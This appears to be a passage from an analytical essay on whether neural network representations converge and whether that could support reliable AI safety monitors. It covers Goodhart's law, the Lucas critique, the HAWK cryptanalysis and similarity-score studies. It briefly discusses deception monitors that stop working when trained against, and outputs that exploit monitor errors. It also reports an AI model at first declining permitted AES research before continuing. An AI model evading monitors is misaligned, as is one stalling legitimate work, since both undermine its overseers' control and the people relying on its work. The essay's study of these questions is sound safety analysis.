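Better data of the same kind can't always replace an intervention. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why with a pair of equations. With numbers filled in, they are

Y = 2X + U

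Z = X + 3Y + V

where U and V are random disturbances. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W is 3U + V. An analyst could use either formula for Z, and both would fit every observation of X, Y and Z equally well. But suppose someone raises Y by 1 and leaves X alone. If the original formula describes the real causes, Z rises by 3. If the substituted one does, Z stays the same.

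Similarity scores describe unmodified networks. Two accounts of convergence could therefore predict all the same scores but different results from editing the part of a network that seems to represent honesty.

No material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. Nothing anyone does could disrupt this law, but Woodward does not count it as invariant because it does not relate changes in one quantity to changes in another. The ban on perpetual motion seems to be the same type of law. A theory could therefore set a firm minimum on the similarity between networks and still not help an engineer predict the effect of an edit.

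### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A.W. Phillips reported that British wages since 1861 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found similar patterns for prices and built them into large forecasting models. Many concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this did not follow, even though he thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and would get better. He objected that the curve depended on people's decisions, which depended on what they expected the government to do. A new policy would change their expectations and so change the curve.

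Lucas illustrated this with a model in which firms sell in many separate markets. A firm sees its own price immediately but doesn't know the general price level. If its price rises, either demand for its product has grown, in which case it should produce more, or all prices have risen, in which case it has no reason to. The firm has to guess, using past experience of how much each kind of price varies. Averaged over all the firms, the result is

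output above trend = βθ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly firms respond to what they think is a rise in their relative price. The other factor, θ, is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and τ² is four times σ². Then θ is 0.8 and βθ is 0.4. If firms expect 2 per cent inflation and get 5 per cent, output is 1.2 per cent above trend (0.4 × 3). An economist who plotted many such years would find that each extra point of inflation went with 0.4 per cent more output. But if the government uses this curve and holds inflation at 5 per cent, firms come to expect 5 per cent and the gain falls to zero. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² rises to equal τ², then θ falls to 0.5 and the slope of the curve falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

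The error can be large in other areas of policy too. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms would treat it as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, because firms would want to invest before the credit ended.

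Lucas also saw a warning in how forecasters kept adjusting their equations to account for recent errors and rarely used data from before 1947. These practices made sense for forecasting the next few quarters, but they suggested that the relationships underlying the models were drifting. Such models can be accurate in the short term but useless for comparing long-term policies. He proposed modeling how people's decisions depend on policy, which he thought feasible only for policies that follow stable, well-understood rules.

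The historical evidence mostly supports Lucas. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used over a century of British data and nearly a century of American data, and found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two biggest came in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates was breaking down. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little sign that the US Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 directly affected the Phillips curve until at least 1982, though it had a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. The critique is therefore useful for identifying which patterns might shift, but it doesn't reliably predict when they will.

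Something similar can happen with a neural network even if it has no expectations about its developers, because training adjusts the network towards whatever they reward. Researchers might find that a pattern of activations reliably accompanies deception in networks trained without a monitor. If developers then penalise that pattern during training, they change the policy under which the link arose, and the link may no longer hold.

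### Goodhart's law and True Names

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a more general version of the same worry. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory, which made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity and a few big lumps of steel when they rewarded weight.

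Some imperfect measures are less fragile than this. If a measure is within ε of the true value for every option, the option with the highest measured value is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the measure can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. A small average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a million answers have quality scores between 0 and 1, and a measure is exactly right about all of them except one worthless answer, which it scores as 1. The average error is one in a million, but anyone who picks the top-scoring answer gets the worthless one.

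Wentworth argues that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working under heavy optimisation. His example is a secure electronic device that might leak secrets through stray radio signals. The designers ensure that the signals have zero correlation with the data inside, but an adversary later extracts the data using more complicated statistics. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so if the signals had zero mutual information with the data, no adversary could learn anything about the data from them.

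For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, since XY is X³. The covariance is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y, so both the covariance and the correlation are 0, and a designer who checked only for correlation would approve the device.

But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is −1 or 1. Before seeing Y, the adversary has log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of uncertainty about X. Afterward, the adversary has no uncertainty a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, which averages 0.667 bits. The mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.918 bits. Seeing Y doubles the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly, from one third to two thirds.

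The adversary could find this leak by comparing Y with X² instead of X, because the covariance of Y and X² is 2/9. A designer who then checked X² would still have to worry about every other formula an adversary might try. Zero mutual information gives a worst-case bound that covers all methods of attack, including ones nobody has thought of, because no calculation on Y can extract information about X that Y does not contain.

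Wentworth concedes that people sometimes find reliable solutions without a True Name. Competition and reputation mostly solved the problem of bad nails long before economists had robust mathematics for either. The one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a secret random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure long before anyone proved it was. But he adds that people also repeatedly got encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because it "is generally nonobvious which pieces are load-bearing". For example, Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

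Wentworth also suggests that True Names should turn up in many different instances of a concept, so researchers can look for them by comparing the instances and working out what they share. On this reasoning, a representation that many separately trained networks share would be a promising candidate. A high similarity score would justify testing it, but it would still have to pass what he calls the "real acid test", which is to show by both experiment and proof that anything fitting the formulation has the other properties people expect of the concept.

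### HAWK and the strength of the search

Nobody has proved outright that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. Cryptographers trust a cipher because capable people have tried to break it and failed. Sometimes they can prove that breaking it would mean solving a certain mathematical problem, but they believe that problem is hard because people have tried to solve it and failed. Carnot relied on the same kind of evidence, failed attempts, when he ruled out perpetual motion.

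HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks from quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. According to the project's website, Hawk, they submitted it in June 2023 to a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was one of 40 candidates in the first round and 14 in the second. In May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, it became one of nine in the third.

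Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the paper was published.

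HAWK's secret and public keys describe the same lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, but the secret key describes it in a more convenient way. To recover the secret key from the public key, an attacker has to find unusually short steps between grid points, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could at least halve the number of dimensions. They didn't know how to find such a symmetry from a public key, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

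The attack finds such a symmetry from the public key alone. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that it reduces the number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about 4 trillion. Even 2¹⁰⁸ operations are far too many for any computer. But for HAWK-256, a small version, the number fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the attack recovered a key in a few hours on one server. Larger keys would restore the security but make HAWK uncompetitive.

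One warning came in 2024, when other researchers broke the original version of the mathematical assumption behind HAWK and its designers amended it. NIST had reported that earlier attacks "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK used. A message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a public mailing-list discussion, quotes NIST as wanting to better understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions". The experts knew that the record was short, but they could not have calculated how much protection that record gave.

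*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack relied on known tools rather than fundamentally new mathematics. It combined them more thoroughly than anyone had before, in an area too few people had studied. The AI agents that found the attack nearly missed it, because one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

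The same model also worked on AES, a standard cipher since 2001 that protects much of the world's data. Few ciphers have received as much scrutiny. At first the model declined to continue, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. After some encouragement from a researcher, it made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical, and it does not apply to the full cipher. In early July 2026, nobody had published a practical way to break either HAWK or AES. This was much better evidence that AES was secure, because people had searched much harder for ways to break it.

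Random testing helps little with this. If a system passes a million random tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million cases of the same kind. But HAWK's users could have exchanged billions of ordinary signatures without learning anything about the attack. Search methods can also improve quickly. According to Anthropic, language models had been unable to analyse even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. Representations that stay similar under today's attempts to separate them may not do so under much stronger attempts, and AI developers may need the similarity to hold against those too.

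### The limits of guarantees

A proof covers only what its assumptions describe. In 1943, engineers at Bell Telephone found that one of their encryption machines caused electrical spikes on an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory, and that they could read the secret message from them. The machine could be used with one-time keys. The mathematics of the one-time pad was sound, but it assumed that an eavesdropper would see only the encrypted message. Cryptographers call the use of such physical leaks a *side-channel attack*, and later attacks have recovered the keys of well-studied ciphers by measuring how long a computer takes to encrypt something or how much power it uses.

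Wentworth's own example has this problem, because no experiment can confirm that the mutual information between two real signals is exactly zero. Suppose two unrelated fair coins both land heads, heads, tails. A naive estimate from those three pairs gives 0.918 bits of mutual information, the same as in the X and X² example, although the true figure is zero. Engineers can collect more data and add shielding, but they can only show that any leak through the channels they have considered is small.

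This limit is serious, but a theory still has an advantage over a fitted pattern. The Bell engineers could say exactly which assumption had failed and shield the machine without doubting the mathematics. When a fitted pattern fails, its users may have no list of assumptions to check.

A harder objection is that some concepts may have no clean formulation. Physicists know the laws that govern how a protein folds, but deriving protein shapes from those laws was too messy to be practical. The method that finally predicted most of them well was AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known structures. Honesty could be even harder to formulate, because a rule against stating anything the system represents as false would still allow it to mislead people by leaving things out. Wentworth is unsure that human values have a True Name. He suggests that researchers could instead look for a True Name for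 a substitute, such as "do what I mean", or for a way of pointing to human values without spelling them out, but he doesn't show that any of these exists.

Some alignment researchers, including Alex Turner, doubt that safety properties need to be adversarially reliable. Unlike a student who wants high marks, one who wants to understand the subject has no reason to look for mistakes in the marking scheme. Likewise, an AI system that cared about the right things would not search for inputs that fooled its own concept of honesty. This seems right about a system that already has good aims, but developers want monitors largely because they are not sure a system has them. If whatever passes the monitor is rewarded, training will tend to favor outputs that exploit the monitor's mistakes, whatever the network's aims. The objection is stronger when developers use the monitor's verdicts neither for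 training nor for choosing between networks.

Even a successful theory of deep learning might not provide worst-case bounds, since the one that Simon and colleagues predict would mainly describe average behaviour. They note that older theories of machine learning gave guarantees for simple systems, but that neural networks perform better than those theories can guarantee or explain. They expect the new theory to help with safety by identifying which features of a network matter, since regulators will find it difficult to govern a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Engineers might also use it to predict how similar two networks' representations should usually be, how much that similarity varies and which changes in training would reduce the variation, but not how a monitor would perform on the worst input.

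## What has been measured about convergence, and does it amount to a law?

A theory of convergence would need a definite pattern to explain, as Newton had in Kepler's laws. To measure convergence, researchers first have to choose a similarity score, and in 2026 they argued mostly about whether the pattern still appears with a different score.

### Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment

The best-known evidence uses a score called *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*. Researchers give the same n inputs to two networks. For each input, they list the k other inputs whose representations are closest to its own, making one list for each network. The input's score is the fraction of the k neighbours that appear on both lists, and the overall score is the average over all n inputs.

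Suppose that two networks represent each of five pictures by a single number (real networks use hundreds or thousands):

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Network B | 50 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

With k = 2, the lists are:

| Input | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
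| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | lorry, wolf | lorry, cat | 0.5 |
| Lorry | car, wolf | car, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, whereas two networks that arranged the pictures at random would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 0.5. The score also depends on the choice of k. With k = 1 these two networks score 1, because each picture has the same closest neighbour in both. Any two networks score 1 with k = 4, because every list then contains all the other pictures. A score therefore means little without k and n.

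The score also ignores distances. The cat is five times as far from the car as from the dog in network A and only a third farther in network B, but the score at k = 1 is still perfect.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) first stated the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and tested it in two ways. They began by comparing 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset, with k = 10. They judged each network's competence by how many of 19 other image tasks it could do at least 80 per cent as well as the best of the 78. The networks that could do more tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did.

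Some of that variety may have come from the training images. Of the 78 networks, 49 had the same small design and training method and differed mainly in the images they were trained on, which were synthetic in some cases.

The second test compared vision networks, which received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received the captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the best score. This score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, and reached about 0.16. At that score, on average, between one and two of a picture's ten nearest pictures had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. Chance would give a score just under 0.01.

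Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 meant strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also tried *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They preferred the neighbour score because it may not matter exactly how a network relates very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

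### Agreement by chance

Two networks can get a high CKA score without having anything in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that if both networks' representations are independent random numbers, the expected score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the network's width (how many numbers it uses for each input) and n is the number of inputs. In the vision–language comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance raised the scores of wider models more. The neighbour score has much less of this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, does not depend on width.

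Researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers will also tend to get higher scores from deeper networks, even if all the agreement is due to chance, because there are more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

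(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below zero counts as zero. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is 0.2.

They then repeated the 2024 comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. It weakened a very clean CKA trend, much as Porian and colleagues' corrections changed Kaplan's equally clean scaling exponent.

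Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The claim about neighbours is better supported than the claim about the overall arrangement. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but still above zero, and the researchers say that they found little evidence of global convergence, not that they disproved it.

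### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a particular car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, a vision network can reasonably choose a picture of a car in the same pose, while a language model can just as reasonably choose a different picture, whose caption is about the same make of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how much this matters. One of them is Alexei Efros, the sceptic who spoke to Quanta Magazine. They took one vision network and one language model, and let them find neighbours in much larger collections:

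| Size of collection | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but it means the two networks share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. But when Koepke and colleagues compared two vision networks or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even with a larger collection.

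The vision–language score was also stable when k grew with the collection so that each list always held 1 per cent of the inputs, or 150,000 neighbours for 15 million inputs. The networks therefore seem to agree on broad categories, such as vehicles, but to organise the details differently.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is really this coarse kind, and they seem right, since a neighbourhood containing a hundredth of a varied collection is not very local. The two groups' measurements are compatible, and the groups disagree mainly about what should count as a neighbourhood.

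Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, which might explain the disagreement over details. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. They used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and measures how well the two rankings match. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, vision and language models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks. On CKA, which gives more weight to the few broadest differences between inputs, they reached 83 to 92 per cent. Missing detail therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

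### Neighbours, distances and "global" agreement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If networks agree on one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason.

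They therefore devised a global score. For each network, they join all the inputs into a tree using the links with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two networks' trees share, regardless of the links' lengths. In the five-picture example, network A's tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–lorry. Network B's tree differs only in having cat–car instead of wolf–car, so the score is 3/4.

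On the same 204 model pairs, the tree score survived calibration and generally rose with the models' capability. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the networks disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10 per cent mismatch removes about 60 per cent of a link's credit, the neighbour score kept 39 per cent of its value and the tree score 35 per cent. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6 per cent. The rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the fall in scores, because a stricter test always lowers them.

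This is good evidence that networks converge more on which inputs go together than on how far apart they are, but it is weaker evidence of global convergence than the score's name suggests. Unless there are ties, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the five-picture example, all three shared links are of this kind, and the only link that joins the animals to the vehicles differs between the networks. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs. They also used the same 1,024 pictures, so their result has the same problem with coarse neighbourhoods.

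Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models and found that agreement between them was stronger globally than locally, which looks like the opposite of Gröger's conclusion. They used a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs. On web text, agreement was about 0.10 when they counted only the nearest 0.5 per cent of inputs, 0.31 for the nearest 20 per cent and 0.53 for all pairs.

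Both results can be true, because a kind of agreement can be high without rising as models improve. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises with improvement, and Wu and Khosla asked where it is highest within a given pair of models. Their local scores also differ, since Wu and Khosla's depends on the order of distances between nearby inputs and not just on which inputs are nearby. The low local figure may be partly statistical, because nearby pairs have similar distances and a small difference between two models can easily reorder them.

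Wu and Khosla also grouped sentences by meaning instead of by their distance in a network. Agreement between models averaged 0.50 among 50 paraphrases of one sentence, compared with 0.48 among 150 varied sentences. It fell to 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. So language models share more than a rough division of text into topics, although some of their agreement on the paraphrases may reflect differences in wording.

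### Untrained networks and differing reasoning

Two language models that represent a question similarly may still work out the answer differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied this with 16 models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

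The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This doesn't fit well with the idea that networks converge because they are all getting closer to reality. In mathematics, the pattern was reversed (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, but did not test this explanation separately.

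They also trained a classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model's answer would be right, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier used changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the test.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of reasoning about them. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Each model's late layers have to prepare an output in its own token vocabulary, which could make these layers less similar across models even if the reasoning were the same. The classifier's advantage is also small, at about three percentage points.

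Their most surprising result came from untrained networks. Randomly initialised models had an average CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. (The trained models scored higher than 0.612 on both hard and easy problems, so the scores evidently depend on how problems and layers are pooled.) CKA is unreliable when networks are wide and there are only 800 inputs, but the neighbour score showed the same pattern, at 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, where chance is below 0.01. The untrained models therefore did resemble each other, presumably because networks of similar design process the same text in similar ways.

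Shuffling the inputs would not remove this resemblance. Shuffling gives the score two networks would get if their representations were unrelated, but two untrained networks can have closely related representations because both receive the same text. A calibrated score above zero is therefore evidence that two networks have something in common, but not that they learned it. Researchers need untrained networks as a second baseline, at least when the networks they compare have similar designs and receive the same kind of input. The problem is smaller for vision–language comparisons because a picture and its caption share no raw data.

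Usama and Chang interpret the result as showing that training makes models diverge. It could also mean that training replaces a trivial resemblance with a smaller but more meaningful one, and we can't tell which is right from the size of the score.

### A check against measured galaxies

All these scores compare networks with each other, but the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is also a claim about reality. Astronomy offers a partial test, because astronomers have independent estimates of many galaxies' properties. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested 11 families of models, with roughly ten million to ten billion parameters, without training them further on astronomical data. They gave the models images from several telescopes and spectra, which record how a galaxy's light is spread across wavelengths. For each model, they fitted linear formulas to predict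 three properties from its representations: redshift (how far the galaxy's light has shifted towards longer wavelengths), the mass of the galaxy's stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

Larger models predicted these properties better. Agreement on neighbours also tracked how well models predicted them, while agreement measured by CKA did not. This held even between images and spectra, which look nothing alike. Borrell and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that networks which agree have learned something real. The evidence is correlational, though, and better models might agree more and predict better without one causing the other.

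A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows how little this agreement can guarantee. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) examined 36 models and found above-chance agreement on neighbours in all 139 comparisons. They then fitted a linear formula for redshift to representations of one telescope's images and applied it unchanged to representations of another telescope's images of the same galaxies.

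The measure of success was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every galaxy the average redshift. Within one telescope's images, R² averaged 0.503. Between telescopes it was negative every time, with a median of −1.43, even though all 31 pairs of representations shared more neighbours than expected by chance.

This can happen because rotating a whole set of representations preserves every distance and every neighbour but changes the direction in which redshift increases, so the old formula no longer works. A tool that reads "honest" from a network's activations is often a similar linear formula. To move it to another network, engineers would need the right translation between the two networks' representations as well as a high similarity score. Such a translation may exist, but Duraphe and colleagues deliberately tested whether the redshift formula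 would work without one.

They also found no tendency for larger models to agree more, after allowing for the models' width and type. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models trained on EEG, the electrical activity of the brain measured at the scalp. The recordings came from six people watching a television comedy. Agreement did not rise consistently with size, but models that better predicted standard features of the recordings agreed more with models from other families, on both the neighbour score and CKA.

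Waehner and colleagues also needed a different chance baseline. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, and ordinary shuffling destroys that continuity, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. They instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other. For one family of EEG models, the raw neighbour score with a vision network rose with model size, but the corrected baseline rose at about the same rate.

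### The conflicts that remain

Differences in method do not explain the clearest remaining conflict, which is over whether overall arrangement converges. The CKA trend mostly disappeared in Gröger's study but remained in the EEG models. Gröger's main comparisons were between different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, while the EEG models all processed the same kind. Overall arrangement might therefore converge within one kind of data but not between kinds, though 14 models and one set of recordings are too few to establish that.

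Results also conflict on whether agreement between networks keeps rising with size or ability. It mostly does in studies of pictures and text, at least with small collections of inputs, but not in the galaxy study. This may be because general-purpose vision models gain less from extra size on telescope images than on ordinary photographs, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate this effect from the other differences between the studies.

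### Convergence as a candidate law

Kepler's third law and the Chinchilla formula each related defined quantities by an equation, and users could find out how large the errors were. Convergence does much worse on the same criteria:

| | Kepler's third law | Chinchilla formula | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A planet's year and distance | Average loss on a given kind of text | Several similarity scores that can disagree |
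| Formula | T² ∝ a³ | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | No agreed formula; a straight-line trend from 2024 |
| Error | Below 0.4% for Kepler's distances | About 1.7% on the original data | Worse than guessing the average for many newer models |
| Range | The known planets | Best near the model sizes and data used for fitting | Not agreed |

Huh and colleagues reported a straight-line relationship between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks. Koepke and colleagues tested whether that line could predict the agreement of newer models. Of the 55 language models they measured, they looked at those that beat the strongest of the 2024 models on at least one benchmark. When ability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line predicted agreement less accurately than giving every new model their average score. Agreement had levelled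 off. The line did better when ability was measured by predicting text or completing everyday descriptions, with R² of 0.49 and 0.30. They did not improve the vision and language models together, which might have raised agreement further.

The results still support a weaker, qualitative claim that different networks group the same inputs together far more often than expected by chance. After calibration, this was true of all 204 vision–language pairs, all 139 astronomical comparisons and all 78 pairs of EEG models from different families. Astronomers before Kepler were in a similar position. They knew that planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round it, which was useful, but they could not calculate a planet's year from its distance.

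Kepler's advance depended partly on finding the right quantities to compare. For convergence, one such quantity may be k/n, the share of inputs that counts as a neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues found that the vision–language score collapsed when they fixed k but stayed about the same when they fixed k/n at 1 per cent. They found the same pattern for video and sound paired with text. If other groups measured the score across a range of k/n values, for many pairs of networks and with untrained networks as a baseline, they might find a curve with constants that others could check.

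## Does convergence survive unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attempts to break it?

Researchers have mostly measured convergence on ordinary photographs, captions and web text, which resemble the networks' training data. A safety monitor would also have to handle unfamiliar inputs, and perhaps some designed to evade it. On unfamiliar inputs, some similarity scores fall and others rise, and a rise can be a bad sign. Researchers who search for inputs on which two networks differ have usually found them.

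### Unfamiliar molecules

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Many predict a structure's energy from the positions of its atoms. Others read molecules written as strings of text or work on proteins, and a few are general language models. The familiar inputs came from OMat24, a collection of simulated materials that many of the atom-based models had trained on. The unfamiliar inputs came from OMol25, a collection of molecules that includes many large and complex structures.

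On the familiar materials, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model, UMA Medium. The weaker models had little in common, even with one another. Models with different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design trained on different data.

On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models did badly, yet they encoded nearly the same information. They now grouped by model design instead of by training data.

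The evidence for this comes from a measure called *information imbalance*. For each structure, the researchers find its nearest neighbour in model A, then check how that neighbour ranks by closeness in model B. The imbalance from A to B is twice the average rank divided by the number of structures. With 1,000 structures, it is 0.002 if the nearest neighbour is always the same in both models, and about 1 if the ranks are random. When the imbalance is near zero in both directions, the two models hold much the same information. Most pairs of models were close to this on the unfamiliar molecules.

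Agreement about the closest neighbours was lower on the molecules than on the materials, so only the broad arrangement had become more alike. Both results can be true because a neighbour that ranks 200th out of 50,000 counts as a miss in a score based only on the nearest 25, but gives an information imbalance of just 0.008.

Two models can agree because both capture little information. Suppose each represents a molecule only by its number of atoms. They would agree perfectly on the distances between molecules and on each molecule's nearest neighbours. But ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so both models would represent them identically, even though ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas.

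The same thing can happen by degrees. Suppose that each model's representation combines a crude feature that every model picks up, with variance c, and finer details that each has learned in its own way, with variance d. If the details are unrelated between models, the correlation between two models is

c/(c + d)

If c and d are equal, the score is 0.5. If unfamiliar inputs remove nine tenths of the variance in the details, it rises to 1/1.1, or 0.91, although both models now encode less. Models that had all learned the correct details would also score highly, so the score alone can't show which has happened. Edamadaka and colleagues could tell the cases apart because they also knew how well the models performed. A shared lack of detail might also explain why Usama and Chang found language models more alike on the problems most of them got wrong.

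UMA's training data included OMol25, and several of the text-based models had been trained on other collections of molecules. The result is therefore most convincing for the models trained only on materials.

Similarity was still useful alongside a measure of performance. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models. On a broader set of chemical tests, it did substantially worse than Orb V3, which did resemble them. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model that performs well but resembles no other good model deserves extra testing before it is used on new inputs.

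### Translating between language models

In the galaxy study by Duraphe and colleagues, a formula for reading redshift from one set of representations failed on another, because nothing translated between the two. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested how well a simple translation works for language models, including when they fit it on unrelated text.

They used five models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. For each pair, they trained a simple classifier on the target model's lists and then froze it. Next they fitted a linear map from the source model's lists to the target's:

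target ≈ source × W + b

where W is a table of numbers and b is a fixed list. The frozen classifier then had to work on the source model's lists after the map had translated them. When the map came from the same kind of text as the task, accuracy usually fell by only a point or two. A harder test used a map fitted only on Wikipedia articles and film reviews:

| Task | Chance | Target model's own accuracy | Accuracy with a map from unrelated text |
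|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 25% | 92.1–93.4% | 71.4–85.9% |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 7% | 99.1–99.2% | 53.5–79.6% |
| Type of question | 17% | 95.4–96.6% | 57.6–65.6% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 33% | 62.4–77.6% | 44.5–64.0% |

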